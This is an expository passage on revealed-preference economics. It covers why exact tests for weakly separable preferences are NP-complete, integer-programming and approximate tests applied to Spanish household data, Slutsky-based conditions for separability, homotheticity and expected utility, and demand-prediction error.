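The puzzles come from a standard NP-complete problem called *3SAT*. Each puzzle has variables, which can be true or false, and clauses. A clause lists three *literals*, for example "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". A solution assigns a value to every variable so that at least one literal in each clause holds.

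**Each variable becomes a pair of bundles.** The separable group contains two goods. For variable number i, Echenique uses the bundles (i, 1/i) and (i + ½, 1/(i + ½)), which we can call Fᵢ and Tᵢ. The first three pairs are:

| Variable | F | T |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.67) |
| x₂ | (2, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.4) |
| x₃ | (3, 0.33) | (3.5, 0.29) |

The two quantities in each of these bundles multiply to 1, so the bundles all lie on one curve. For each bundle there are prices at which it costs $1 and every other bundle on the curve costs more. For example, when both goods cost 50 cents, F₁ costs $1 and T₁ costs about $1.08. A shopper who has $1 and buys F₁ could not have afforded T₁, so her choice doesn't reveal how she ranks the two. Because the data leave each pair unranked, her ranking of Tᵢ and Fᵢ can represent the variable xᵢ, which is true if she ranks Tᵢ above Fᵢ and false otherwise.

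**Separability keeps each variable's truth value the same in every clause.** A variable can appear in many clauses, so its pair of bundles must appear many times, with different amounts of the other goods each time. If preferences are weakly separable, the shopper must always rank the pair the same way. Without separability, she could treat x₁ as true in one clause and false in another.

**Each clause becomes a chain.** Take the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Let a, b and c be three different combinations of the other goods, and write (T₁, a) for the bundle made up of T₁ and a. The purchases for this clause reveal three strict preferences:

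(T₁, a) ≻ (T₂, b)

(F₂, b) ≻ (F₃, c)

(T₃, c) ≻ (F₁, a)

These comparisons don't form a cycle, because no bundle on the right also appears on the left. Now suppose all three literals fail, so x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. The shopper then ranks F₁ at least as high as T₁, T₂ above F₂, and F₃ at least as high as T₃. By separability, these rankings still hold when she adds the same other goods to both bundles in a pair. The three pieces now join up:

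(T₁, a) ≻ (T₂, b) ≻ (F₂, b) ≻ (F₃, c) ≽ (T₃, c) ≻ (F₁, a) ≽ (T₁, a).

The chain ends where it began, so no utility function can produce it. If any of the three literals holds, a link is missing. For example, if x₂ is false, she ranks (F₂, b) at least as high as (T₂, b), so the chain that starts at (T₁, a) stops at (T₂, b).

Prices must produce these comparisons and no others. On the day she buys (T₁, a), she must reveal that she prefers it to (T₂, b) without revealing anything about (F₂, b), which differs from (T₂, b) only in the group goods. Echenique solves this with an intermediate purchase. She first reveals that she prefers (T₁, a) to a bundle containing T₂, slightly more of both group goods, and a different extra good. She then buys that bundle on a day when the two group goods cost 20 cents and $1.25 a unit and everything else is free. If the bundle has 0.007 units more of each group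 good, she spends about $1.01. That day (T₂, b) would have cost $1 and (F₂, b) $1.025, so of the two she could have afforded only (T₂, b). Each of the three comparisons takes two purchases, so a clause needs six.

The purchases for one clause use two group goods and six others. Echenique adds a ninth good and doubles its quantity from each clause to the next. Bundles from later clauses then always rank above bundles from earlier ones, so no cycle can include bundles from two clauses. The clauses affect one another only through the rankings of the pairs.

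If the puzzle has no solution, every ranking of the pairs creates a cycle in some clause, and the data can't fit weak separability. Echenique also proved the converse by constructing a separable utility function from any solution. A computer can quickly convert a puzzle with 100 clauses into a list of 600 purchases. A fast exact test for weak separability would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

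### Why the number of goods matters

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability*, had already proved that checking Varian's conditions is NP-complete, but their result put no limit on the number of goods. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2012), *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability*, merges that paper with one by Per Hjertstrand. Its proof uses two observations and four goods for each literal, so a puzzle with 100 three-literal clauses becomes 600 observations of 1,200 goods. Echenique's proof also needs 600 observations, but only nine goods.

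Few economists work with data on 1,200 goods. Echenique notes that Angus Deaton's classic 1974 study of British consumption used nine, and that the Spanish data used by Cherchye and his co-authors have fifteen. If a hardness proof needs more goods for bigger puzzles, the test could still be easy for any fixed, small number of goods. This was plausible because having few goods limits the patterns that choices can form. With two goods, for example, checking pairs of purchases is enough to test GARP. Echenique notes that any pattern of comparisons is easy to recreate with unlimited goods, but with nine he had to find a specific pattern that encodes a clause and can arise from real prices.

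His result holds for nine or more goods, since an analyst can always add irrelevant goods. He thinks a better construction could probably use fewer than nine, but his proof doesn't cover that case.

### What the theorem covers

Echenique's claim that no test for separability can be practical on large datasets goes further than his proof. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, defines as the largest number of operations an algorithm needs on any dataset of a given size. A method could be slow on some datasets but fast on nearly all those that economists collect. Cherchye and his co-authors say that their theorem doesn't rule this out. The purchases in Echenique's proof, with bundles placed along a curve and a ninth good that doubles from clause to clause, don't resemble those of a real household.

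The theorem also covers only tests that always give the right answer, and only how their computation grows with the number of observations. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, by Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, attributes the hardness to the knife-edge nature of exact tests, which a test with a small chance of error can avoid.

Still, long computations have limited researchers in other revealed-preference problems, and Smeulders quotes three teams that cut their calculations short. One looked for violations of GARP only in cycles of two, three or four purchases. Another reported bounds instead of exact figures for some participants. A third had 25 periods of data but tested only eight consecutive periods at a time.

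### Exact answers from integer programming

Cherchye, Demuynck and their co-authors also gave a practical way to run the exact test. They rewrote Varian's conditions as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1.

The first step is to remove the products. Multiplying all the prices in one observation by the same number doesn't change what was affordable, so the imaginary prices rᵗ and 1/μᵗ can become μᵗrᵗ and 1. Bundle s was then affordable in observation t if

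μᵗ rᵗ · (zᵗ − zˢ) + (vᵗ − vˢ) ≥ 0.

Each unknown here multiplies only known numbers. In the ticket example, the condition 10 + v¹/μ² ≤ 13 becomes v¹ ≤ 3μ².

The second step is to replace the search for cycles with a search for a ranking. GARP holds exactly when the analyst can assign each observation a number uᵗ so that uᵗ ≥ uˢ whenever bundle s was affordable in observation t, and uᵗ > uˢ whenever it would have cost strictly less. A linear program can't express "whenever", so the authors added a switch Xᵗˢ for each ordered pair, which is 1 if uᵗ ≥ uˢ and 0 if not. The full program is

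vˢ − vᵗ ≤ μᵗ qᵗ · (yˢ − yᵗ)

uᵗ − uˢ < Xᵗˢ

Xᵗˢ − 1 ≤ uᵗ − uˢ

μᵗ rᵗ · (zᵗ − zˢ) + (vᵗ − vˢ) < Xᵗˢ Aᵗ

(Xᵗˢ − 1) Aˢ ≤ μˢ rˢ · (zᵗ − zˢ) + (vᵗ − vˢ).

The u's, v's and μ's lie between 0 and 1, and each Aᵗ is a fixed number large enough that its line has no effect when the switch is in the other position. The first line again contains the Afriat inequalities for the group. The next two make the switch agree with the ranking. If the switch is off, the fourth line requires bundle s to have been too expensive in observation t. If it is on, the fifth line requires bundle t to have cost at least as much as bundle s at the prices of observation s.

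Once every binary variable has a value, the remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. The hard part is finding values that make it feasible. With eight observations there are 56 binary variables, and with 120 there are 14,280, but a good solver can rule out many combinations of values at once.

In principle, this test makes no errors in either direction. But solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so the implementation uses weak ones with a tiny safety margin. This makes the conditions slightly stricter, so a dataset that only just fits could fail the test. With a large dataset, the solver may also run out of time without giving an answer.

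The program was applied to a Spanish survey that recorded household spending every quarter between 1985 and 1997. It tested whether the 1,585 households with eight quarters of data treated all other nondurable goods as separable from food, drink and restaurant meals. About 91% of the households satisfied GARP, but only 54% also satisfied weak separability.

Pooling households whose members had the same ages produced larger datasets. On a laptop, the test took an average of 0.02 seconds for 8 observations, 0.6 seconds for 32, about 5 seconds for 64 and about 51 seconds for 120. Doubling the observations from 32 to 64 multiplied the time by about nine, which is slightly faster than cubic growth but far slower than exponential growth.

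However, all 174 pooled datasets with 32 or more observations failed the test, which is unsurprising because they combined the choices of several households. A solver can probably reject a dataset with many contradictions much faster than it can settle a close case, so these times give little idea of how long the program needs on a large dataset that satisfies weak separability or narrowly violates it.

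The exact test also assumes that every quantity is recorded without error. If the recorded quantities contained random errors with a standard deviation of just 0.35%, a statistical test at the 5% level could reject weak separability for only 2.6% of the 732 households that failed the exact test. The statistical test is deliberately cautious, so it probably understates the number of real failures, but many of the exact rejections could come from tiny recording errors.

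### Faster tests that can be wrong

Before the integer program, analysts used faster tests that can err in one direction. The simplest tests GARP twice, once on all the goods and once on the group alone. Weakly separable preferences imply both conditions, so failing either rules them out, but passing both does not establish weak separability. The four days of tickets and petrol pass both. Among the Spanish households, 83% passed both, as did 64% of those that failed the exact test.

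*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) uses necessary conditions for weak separability to estimate the share of the space of possible choices that it allows. With 24 goods in six groups of four, the estimated share is 0.07. This is an upper limit, because some choices that satisfy the necessary conditions don't fit weak separability. For additive separability, which has an exact linear test, the share is 0.005. With three groups of eight goods, the shares are much closer in relative terms, at 0.73 for weak separability and 0.66 for additive separability.

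Varian's own procedure has the opposite weakness, because it can reject data that fit weak separability. It runs the same two GARP tests, then picks one set of scores vᵗ and multipliers μᵗ that satisfies the inequalities for the group. With those numbers fixed, it runs an ordinary GARP test on the imaginary dataset. Data that pass fit weak separability, because the procedure has found numbers that satisfy all of Varian's conditions, but data that fail might have passed with different numbers.

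The ticket example shows how this can happen. Without day 4, the purchases fit weak separability as long as the cinema ranks above the concert. But the ticket purchases alone don't show which ticket she prefers, so a procedure could easily give each ticket a score of 2 and having no ticket a score of 0, with μ¹ = μ³ = 0.5 and μ² = 1. At the imaginary prices of day 2, the day 1 bundle then costs 10 + 2/1 = $12, which is less than the $13 she spent. Each purchase is then revealed preferred to the other, so the data fail. Raising the cinema score to 3.5 and μ¹ to 0.8 also satisfies the ticket inequalities. The day 1 bundle then costs $13.50 on day 2, more than she spent, so the data pass.

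In 2003, Adrian Fleissig and Gerald Whitney proposed a better way to pick the numbers. They started from a *superlative index*, a formula from price statistics that combines many quantities into one and closely approximates a wide range of utility functions. A linear program then adjusts the numbers to satisfy the group's inequalities. Their test can still reject data that fit, but it does so much less often than Varian's procedure. Of the Spanish households that passed the exact test, it rejected about 7%, while Varian's procedure rejected 25%. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that Hjertstrand's simulations also found a heavy bias towards rejection in Varian's procedure and considerably less in Fleissig and Whitney's.

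| Test | Can it wrongly accept? | Can it wrongly reject? | Spanish households that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP on all goods and on the group | Yes | No | 1,323 (83%) |
| Integer program | No | Only in borderline cases | 853 (54%) |
| Fleissig and Whitney's test | No | Yes | 794 (50%) |
| Varian's procedure | No | Yes | 636 (40%) |

In 1994, Swofford and Whitney gave all of Varian's inequalities, including those with products of unknowns, to a nonlinear solver. Any solution it finds proves that the data fit. But such solvers often stop at a local optimum, so failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. The problem also grows quickly with the number of observations, and 60 observations produce at least 3,540 linear and 3,540 nonlinear constraints.

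An analyst can run the fast tests first and use the exact test, an integer program, only for the cases they leave undecided. For the Spanish households, the two GARP tests would classify 262 as failures, and Fleissig and Whitney's test would classify 794 as passes. Only the exact test could classify the remaining 529 households, a third of the total.

### Other hard tests, and an easy one

Testing for weak separability is computationally hard, and so is finding the largest mutually consistent set of observations in a dataset that fails GARP. *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) gives an algorithm for the version of the second problem that uses the strong axiom, but the algorithm can take exponential time.

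In their work on goodness-of-fit measures, Cherchye and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a consistent set that is at least a fixed fraction of the size of the largest one, however small the fraction. This result holds unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that computing Varian's separate efficiency numbers for each observation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

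Their construction is easier to follow than Echenique's. It uses a well-known hard problem in which a host wants to invite as many people as possible without inviting any two who dislike each other. Each person is assigned one observation and one good. In that observation, the shopper buys a unit of the person's own good for $1, the goods of people whom that person dislikes cost almost nothing, and all other goods cost $2. Two purchases contradict each other exactly when the two people dislike each other, so the largest consistent set of purchases gives the largest guest list. Unlike Echenique's construction, this one leaves open whether the problem is hard with only a few goods, because it needs a new good for each observation.

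Exact tests are also hard for households with more than one decision maker. In *collective* models, each member has their own preferences, and the household's purchases result from bargaining between members. The analyst sees what the household bought but not whose preferences each purchase reflects. Crama, Demuynck and colleagues showed that testing the two-member versions of GARP and the strong axiom is NP-complete. As with separability, researchers have turned to integer programming. *Nonparametric Tests of Collectively Rational Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2008) developed an integer programming test for models in which members share some goods and care about each other's consumption.

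A large number of possibilities doesn't always make a test hard, as He and Hu showed with their test for surveys. In their setting, a respondent answers the same questions in several rounds under different budgets, and the analyst asks whether one ideal set of answers, called the peak, could explain all the rounds. In each round, the peak can lie in one of two directions from the answers given. Once the analyst knows these directions, only a GARP test remains. Most combinations of directions can't occur, because the first question on which the peak differs from a round's answers determines that round's direction. The analyst therefore needs to know only the longest run of opening answers that the peak shares with any round, and where the peak's next answer falls among the next answers of the rounds that share that run.

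Separability has no such shortcut in Echenique's construction, because how a shopper ranks one pair of bundles does not restrict how she ranks the next. Even for surveys, the shortcut works only for testing whether all the rounds fit. He and Hu proved that finding the largest set of rounds that share a peak is NP-hard, because a fast method for it would also find the largest consistent set of purchases in any consumer dataset.

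## Stating a preference class as a condition on the demand function

The exact test for weak separability is slow because receipts show only some of a shopper's rankings, and the test has to search through the possible ways to fill in the rest. A demand function leaves no rankings to fill in, because it gives her purchases at every budget. It therefore also gives how those purchases change when one price rises by a cent or her income rises by a dollar. For many classes, preferences belong to the class if an equation in these changes holds at every budget, and fall outside it otherwise. The equation contains no unknowns to search for. An analyst has only an estimate of the demand function, but the equations are easiest to understand when the function is known.

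Gauthier and colleagues call such a condition a *functional restriction*. It is a rule R that assigns every demand function a number that is zero or more, with R(x) = 0 exactly when x belongs to the class. The analyst can turn an equation into such a number by subtracting one side from the other at each budget and averaging the absolute differences over all budgets. To be usable, a restriction must also change little when the demand function changes little, because estimates contain errors. A rule that assigns 0 to demand functions in the class and 1 to all others does not meet this requirement.

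### The Slutsky matrix

Most of these equations describe how purchases respond to a price change once the shopper has received enough money to keep buying her old basket. Take the shopper who buys four loaves of bread before anything else, then splits the remaining money equally between more bread and cheese. If bread costs p_b, cheese costs p_c and she can afford the four loaves, her demand function is

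loaves = 2 + I / (2p_b)

wedges = (I − 4p_b) / (2p_c).

With $8 and both prices at $1, she buys six loaves and two wedges. Suppose cheese goes up by 10 cents. Her two wedges now cost 20 cents more, so we give her 20 cents. Half of that goes on bread, and she buys 0.1 more loaves, which is one loaf per dollar of price increase. Economists call this the *substitution effect* of the price of cheese on bread. For any goods i and j, the formula is

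S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j · ∂x_i/∂I.

The first term is the change in demand for good i per unit change in the price of good j, with income held fixed. The derivative ∂x_i/∂I is the *income effect*, the extra amount of good i that she buys per extra dollar of income. It is multiplied by x_j because a one-dollar rise in the price of good j adds x_j dollars to the cost of her old basket. The *Slutsky matrix* contains S_ij for every pair of goods.

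If bread goes up by 10 cents instead, her old basket costs 60 cents more. Without compensation she would buy 0.2 fewer wedges, but the 60 cents pays for 0.3 more, so she ends up with 0.1 more. Her full matrix is:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves | −1 | 1 |
| Wedges | 1 | −1 |

Utility maximization has functional restrictions of its own. Hurwicz and Uzawa's 1971 conditions require the Slutsky matrix S to be symmetric and negative semidefinite. Symmetry means that S_ij − S_ji = 0 for every pair of goods. Negative semidefiniteness means that if several prices change slightly, multiplying each price change by the compensated change in purchases of that good and adding up the products never gives a positive number. With two goods, the symmetry equation holds automatically for any consumer who spends all her money and responds only to relative prices.

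### Weak separability

At the shopper's best bundle, the relative price of two goods equals her *marginal rate of substitution*, the rate at which she is just willing to swap one for the other. In *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) define weak separability as the condition that these rates between goods in the same group do not depend on the quantity of any good outside it. For smooth utility functions, this is equivalent to giving each group its own score, a theorem that *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) credits to Steven Goldman and Hirofumi Uzawa.

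Checking the definition of separability directly would require inverting the demand function to get prices from quantities. Uzawa and Goldman (1964), in *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, avoided this by restating separability in terms of the Slutsky matrix.

Their condition follows from how a person with separable preferences can plan her spending. In 1957, Robert Strotz described a plan in which she divides her income between groups of goods, then spends each group's allotment "with no further references to purchases in other branches". The price of petrol can still affect how many cinema tickets she buys, but only by changing how much money she sets aside for tickets. *Myopic Separability* quotes Robert Pollak making the same point about food in 1971. Pollak would have preferred a theory in which only income and the prices of foods affect how much Swiss cheese a person buys,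 but separability doesn't imply that.

Extra income also affects her ticket purchases only through the ticket budget. A compensated rise in the price of petrol and a rise in income must therefore change her cinema and concert tickets in the same proportions. If an extra dollar of income buys twice as many additional cinema tickets as concert tickets, a compensated rise in the petrol price must also change cinema tickets by twice as much as concert tickets. In symbols, for any good j outside the group, S_ij divided by ∂x_i/∂I is the same for every good i in the group.

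Applying this to both groups, and using the symmetry of the matrix, gives the condition of Uzawa and Goldman. For every good i in one group and every good j in the other,

S_ij = κ · ∂x_i/∂I · ∂x_j/∂I.

The number κ may change from budget to budget, but at any one budget it must be the same for all such pairs.

With three goods split into {1} and {2, 3}, there are only two pairs, S₁₂ = κ · ∂x₁/∂I · ∂x₂/∂I and S₁₃ = κ · ∂x₁/∂I · ∂x₃/∂I. Multiplying the first by ∂x₃/∂I and the second by ∂x₂/∂I makes the right-hand sides equal, so κ drops out:

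S₁₂ · ∂x₃/∂I − S₁₃ · ∂x₂/∂I = 0.

*Cobb-Douglas* demand, in which a person always spends a fixed share αᵢ of her money on each good, should satisfy this, because those preferences are separable however one groups the goods. Her demand is x_i = αᵢI/p_i. The price of another good doesn't appear in it, so the first term of the Slutsky formula is zero and S_ij = αᵢαⱼI/(p_i p_j). Both products in the equation are then α₁α₂α₃I/(p₁p₂p₃), and their difference is zero. (Here κ is simply her income.)

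As a check, suppose she has $80 and spends half on petrol at $2 a liter, a quarter on cinema tickets at $5 and a quarter on concert tickets at $10. She buys 20 liters, four cinema tickets and two concert tickets. She would spend an extra dollar on 0.25 liters, 0.05 cinema tickets and 0.025 concert tickets. So S₁₂ = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and S₁₃ = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the equation gives 1 × 0.025 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.

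Now take someone who spends half her money on bread and the other half on tea and coffee, which she readily swaps for each other. Her demand is

tea = I · p_c / (2p_t(p_t + p_c))

coffee = I · p_t / (2p_c(p_t + p_c))

bread = I / (2p_b),

where p_t, p_c and p_b are the prices of tea, coffee and bread. With $16 and all prices at $1, she buys 4 units of tea, 4 of coffee and 8 of bread, and an extra dollar buys 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 units. The substitution effect is 3 between tea and coffee and 2 between tea and bread. For the split {tea} and {coffee, bread}, the equation gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, so her preferences are not separable that way. Dearer tea pushes her mostly towards coffee, while extra income goes mostly on bread. For the split {bread} and {tea, coffee}, both substitution effects are 2 and both income effects are 0.25, so the equation gives zero, as it should.

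The number of equations grows only modestly with the number of goods. Two groups of m and n goods need mn − 1 equations at each budget, so nine goods split into groups of four and five need 19. Checking them doesn't involve ranking bundles, and the number of equations doesn't depend on how many purchases the analyst has recorded. The remaining difficulty is getting the demand function.

Both forms of the condition can misclassify preferences when some income effects are zero. The equation with κ can fail even when preferences are separable. For example, the utility function x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃ is separable across {1} and {2, 3}. Once the consumer is buying some of good 1, every extra dollar goes on it, so the income effects on goods 2 and 3 are zero. But S₁₂ is 1/p₂, and no κ can make a product containing a zero equal to that. The equation without κ can hold even when preferences aren't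 separable, because both sides can be zero. Suppose four goods are split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and utility is x₁ plus any function of the other three. Goods 3 and 4 have no income effects, so every equation holds, even if the ranking of goods 3 and 4 depends on good 2. Gauthier and colleagues therefore require that, at every budget, at least one good in each group has a nonzero income effect. Their 2024 draft wrote the three-good condition as an equality of two ratios, S₁₂/S₁₃ and (∂x₂/∂I)/(∂x₃/∂I), which is undefined when a denominator is zero. The 2026 draft multiplies out the denominators.

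Separability doesn't imply that the ratio of cinema to concert tickets is independent of the price of petrol. A higher petrol price may shrink the ticket budget, and someone with less to spend on tickets may drop the concerts first. Blackorby and colleagues show that independence of the ratio corresponds to separability of the *indirect* utility function, which gives the highest utility a person can reach at given prices and income. In general neither kind of separability implies the other, but they coincide if preferences within each group are homothetic, because the ratio then doesn't depend on the size of the ticket budget.

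### Homotheticity

The 2024 and 2026 drafts by Gauthier and colleagues state that preferences are homothetic exactly when the second derivative of demand with respect to income is zero. A zero second derivative means that, at fixed prices, purchases of each good follow a straight line as income rises. Homothetic preferences have this property, but so do some non-homothetic preferences, such as those of the bread and cheese shopper.

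Her insistence on four loaves might seem to be the problem, but an ordinary utility function gives the same result. Take

u = log(x₁ + 1) + log(x₂ + 2),

which satisfies all the assumptions in the drafts. When both prices are $1, the best bundle makes x₁ + 1 equal to x₂ + 2, so demand is x₁ = (I + 1)/2 and x₂ = (I − 1)/2 at any income above $1. She buys (2, 1) with $3 and (3, 2) with $5. Each extra dollar adds half a unit of each good, so the second derivative is zero. But the first good takes two thirds of her spending at $3 and three fifths at $5, so her preferences are not homothetic.

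The error is in the last step of the proof. A person with no income buys nothing, so the drafts conclude that each straight line must pass through zero, which would make purchases proportional to income. But they assume that all incomes lie between two positive numbers, and a line that is straight over that range can bend before it reaches zero. In the example it bends at $1, because below that income she buys only the first good.

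A correct condition is

x_i − I · ∂x_i/∂I = 0 for every good i.

If preferences are homothetic, multiplying income by t multiplies every purchase by t, so x_i(p, tI) = t · x_i(p, I). Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives the condition I · ∂x_i/∂I = x_i. Conversely, if the condition holds, the derivative of x_i/I with respect to income, (I · ∂x_i/∂I − x_i)/I², is zero, so neither x_i/I nor the share of income spent on good i changes with income.

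For the utility function above, the condition gives (2, 1) − 3 × (½, ½) = (½, −½) at an income of $3, and the same at $5. For the bread and cheese shopper's first trip, it gives (2, −2). The condition therefore identifies both sets of preferences as non-homothetic. It also needs only first derivatives, which are usually easier to estimate than second derivatives.

The simulations in the 2024 draft could not have exposed the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues generated their data from the *almost ideal demand system*, a standard family of formulas in which each good's spending share changes with the logarithm of income. In that family, purchases follow a straight line only if the shares don't change with income, so the two conditions always agree.

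### Substitutes and complements

Some classes restrict the sign of a response instead of its exact size. Two goods are *gross complements* if a rise in the price of one reduces purchases of the other, and *gross substitutes* if the rise increases those purchases. *Net* complements and substitutes are defined by the sign of the compensated response, S_ij.

The gross definition can give different answers depending on which price changes. When the price of bread rises, the bread and cheese shopper buys less cheese, because her four loaves leave her with less money. When the price of cheese rises, she buys the same amount of bread. Cheese therefore looks like a complement to bread, but bread looks unrelated to cheese. With compensation, both effects are +1, so the goods are net substitutes. The Slutsky matrix is symmetric, so the net definition always gives the same answer whichever price changes.

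Gauthier and colleagues turn the gross definition into a functional restriction by using

max{0, ∂x_i/∂p_j},

which is zero at every budget exactly when a higher price for good j never increases purchases of good i. For substitutes, a minus sign goes in front of the derivative, and for the net versions S_ij replaces it. This treats a response of exactly zero as satisfying both definitions. A pair of goods can also fail both, if they are complements at some budgets and substitutes at others.

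The 2024 draft used a function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the derivative changes sign, and it printed the signs in reverse. The new version corrects the signs and uses a function that grows gradually with the size of the violation, so a tiny error in an estimated derivative can no longer change a perfect score to a complete failure.

### Expected utility

For choices under risk, each good is again a payment in one state of the world. Kubler and colleagues gave a condition on the demand function as well as their test for finite datasets. It uses the ratio

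k_s = (p₁/π₁) / (p_s/π_s),

which compares the adjusted prices of payments in states 1 and s. At an expected-utility maximizer's best bundle, u′(x₁)/u′(x_s) = k_s, where u′ is the extra utility from another dollar. Once we know x₁ and k_s, this equation determines x_s. So there must be a single function f, the same for every state, with

x_s = f(x₁, k_s).

The function must increase in k_s, and f(x, 1) must equal x, so that a person facing equal adjusted prices in two states buys the same amount in both. Income and the prices and probabilities of other states can affect x_s only through x₁. With logarithmic utility, for example, f is k_s · x₁, so if three states are equally likely and payments in them cost $1, $2 and $4 per unit, someone who buys 12 units in the first state must buy 6 in the second and 3 in the third.

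For demand that comes from some utility function, this condition is necessary and sufficient when there are at least three states, but it isn't sufficient when there are only two. Kubler and colleagues construct a utility function that isn't an expected utility but still leads to x₂ = (2k₂ − 1) · x₁, which has all the required properties.

They also give an equivalent set of conditions on derivatives, again for three or more states:

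- S₁ⱼ/(∂x₁/∂I) = S_ij/(∂x_i/∂I) for all different states i and j other than state 1. This is a simplified form of Uzawa and Goldman's condition for additive separability, which requires the same κ for every pair of goods.
- ∂xⱼ/∂π_s = −Sⱼ_s · p_s/π_s. Raising the probability of a state by 1% must have the same effect as cutting its price by 1% with compensation.
- Payments in two states are equal only if their adjusted prices are equal.

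We can check the second of these conditions only if the probabilities vary, because a person's u might depend on them. She would then look exactly like an expected-utility maximizer at any fixed probabilities, but her u would be different at new ones. An experiment that changes only prices and incomes can't detect this, and neither can the exact test for finite data if the probabilities never change.

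### Betweenness preferences

People often violate expected utility in experiments, so economists have proposed weaker theories. One of these, *betweenness*, requires that if a person is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between either of them and a lottery that picks one of the two at random. Eddie Dekel showed in 1986 that such preferences have a utility V that satisfies

V = π₁u(x₁, V) + … + π_S u(x_S, V).

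V appears on both sides, so the value of another dollar in one state can depend on how well off the person is overall. The best bundle still satisfies an equation like the one for expected utility, but it now contains V, which the analyst can't observe. Gauthier and colleagues get around this by using the first two states to work out V from x₁, x₂ and k₂. With V known, the equation for any other state s determines x_s, so

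x_s = f(x₁, x₂, k₂, k_s).

The 2024 draft left out k₂, although the calculation of V needs it. In terms of derivatives, any small change in prices and income that leaves x₁, x₂, k₂ and k_s unchanged must also leave x_s unchanged. The 2026 draft states this condition without holding k₂ fixed, but its proof does hold it fixed. If k₂ is allowed to vary, people with betweenness preferences can fail the condition.

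Even the corrected condition can reject a demand function only if there are at least five states. With S states, the analyst can vary S prices and one income, but multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the budget unchanged, so there are only S independent ways to change it. Keeping four quantities fixed removes four of these. With three or four states, none remain, so every smooth demand function satisfies the condition. Ahn's experiment, for example, had three states, so the condition could not have rejected any subject.

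With five or more states, the condition is necessary for betweenness, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient. A demand function may have the required form even if no u satisfies the equation for V, so passing the test doesn't establish betweenness. Gauthier and colleagues note that this test is weaker than the one for expected utility, which has a complete characterization.

### Preferences with kinks

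Equations in derivatives describe demand near one budget at a time, and only where demand is smooth. They can therefore miss differences between theories that appear only at a kink. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of expected utility and *rank-dependent* expected utility, in which the weight on a payment depends on whether it is one of the better or worse outcomes.

Suppose a pessimist with logarithmic utility bets on a fair coin, putting a weight of 0.6 on the smaller payment and 0.4 on the larger. If heads tickets cost more than one and a half times as much as tails tickets, she buys more tails tickets and behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximizer who thinks heads has a 60% chance. If the prices are reversed, she behaves like one who thinks heads has a 40% chance. An equation in price and income derivatives that holds for every expected-utility maximizer, whatever her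 beliefs, therefore holds for the pessimist in both price ranges. Her utility function departs from expected utility only where the two payments are equal, because the weights switch there and her indifference curves have a kink.

Because of the kink, she buys equal numbers of both tickets whenever neither costs more than one and a half times as much as the other. An expected-utility maximizer who knows the coin is fair would do so only at equal prices. The last of the three conditions from Kubler and colleagues would detect this difference because it concerns the amounts she buys, not their derivatives. The derivative-based restrictions of Gauthier and colleagues do not apply to her, because they assume a twice continuously differentiable demand function and hers has corners at both ends of this price range.

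## How far a finite sample pins down a demand function

The equations for homotheticity and weak separability apply to a whole demand function, but an analyst with fifty receipts knows the shopper's demand at only fifty budgets. Many demand functions pass through those points. The analyst can use one of them to infer the shopper's demand at other budgets only if all the reasonable candidates give nearly the same demand there.

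Andreu Mas-Colell settled what happens with endless data. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, a later version of their 2020 paper, credit him with two results. In 1977 he showed that demand at every budget identifies the preference behind it, as long as preferences satisfy a smoothness condition. Without the condition, two different preferences can produce exactly the same demand function. In 1978 he considered a growing list of purchases whose budgets eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible budget. If the analyst picks any preference that rationalizes the first n purchases, her picks converge to the true preference as n grows. (The 2024 draft by Gauthier and colleagues dates the convergence result to 1977.)

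Convergence does not guarantee accuracy at any particular sample size n. The theorem would still hold if the demand function the analyst picked were far from the true one after a thousand purchases and close to it only after a million. In the same draft, Gauthier and colleagues describe a naive procedure that runs into this problem. The analyst picks one demand function that fits the data, checks whether it belongs to the class, and reports the answer. Other functions also fit, and some may give the opposite answer, so she can't draw a conclusion about the shopper. To do so, she needs a limit on how far the function she picked can be from the true one.

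### Average demand error

The *average demand error* between two demand functions x and x′ is the expected distance between the bundles they give at a random budget:

err(x, x′) = ∫ ‖x(p, I) − x′(p, I)‖ dμ.

Here μ is the distribution from which the analyst draws her budgets, and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance between bundles.

The rule "spend three quarters on bread" fitted all three receipts of the shopper who buys four loaves first, but it doesn't always predict what she buys. Suppose both prices are always $1 and her income is equally likely to be $8 or $20. The rule is exactly right at $8, but at $20 it predicts fifteen loaves and five wedges of cheese when she buys twelve and eight, a distance of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. The average demand error is half of that, 2.12. If she has $20 on only one trip in twenty, the error falls to 0.21, even though the rule is just as wrong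 on that trip. The measure gives little weight to mistakes at budgets the analyst is unlikely to draw, which is reasonable because the analyst will have little data there.

### Probably approximately correct learning

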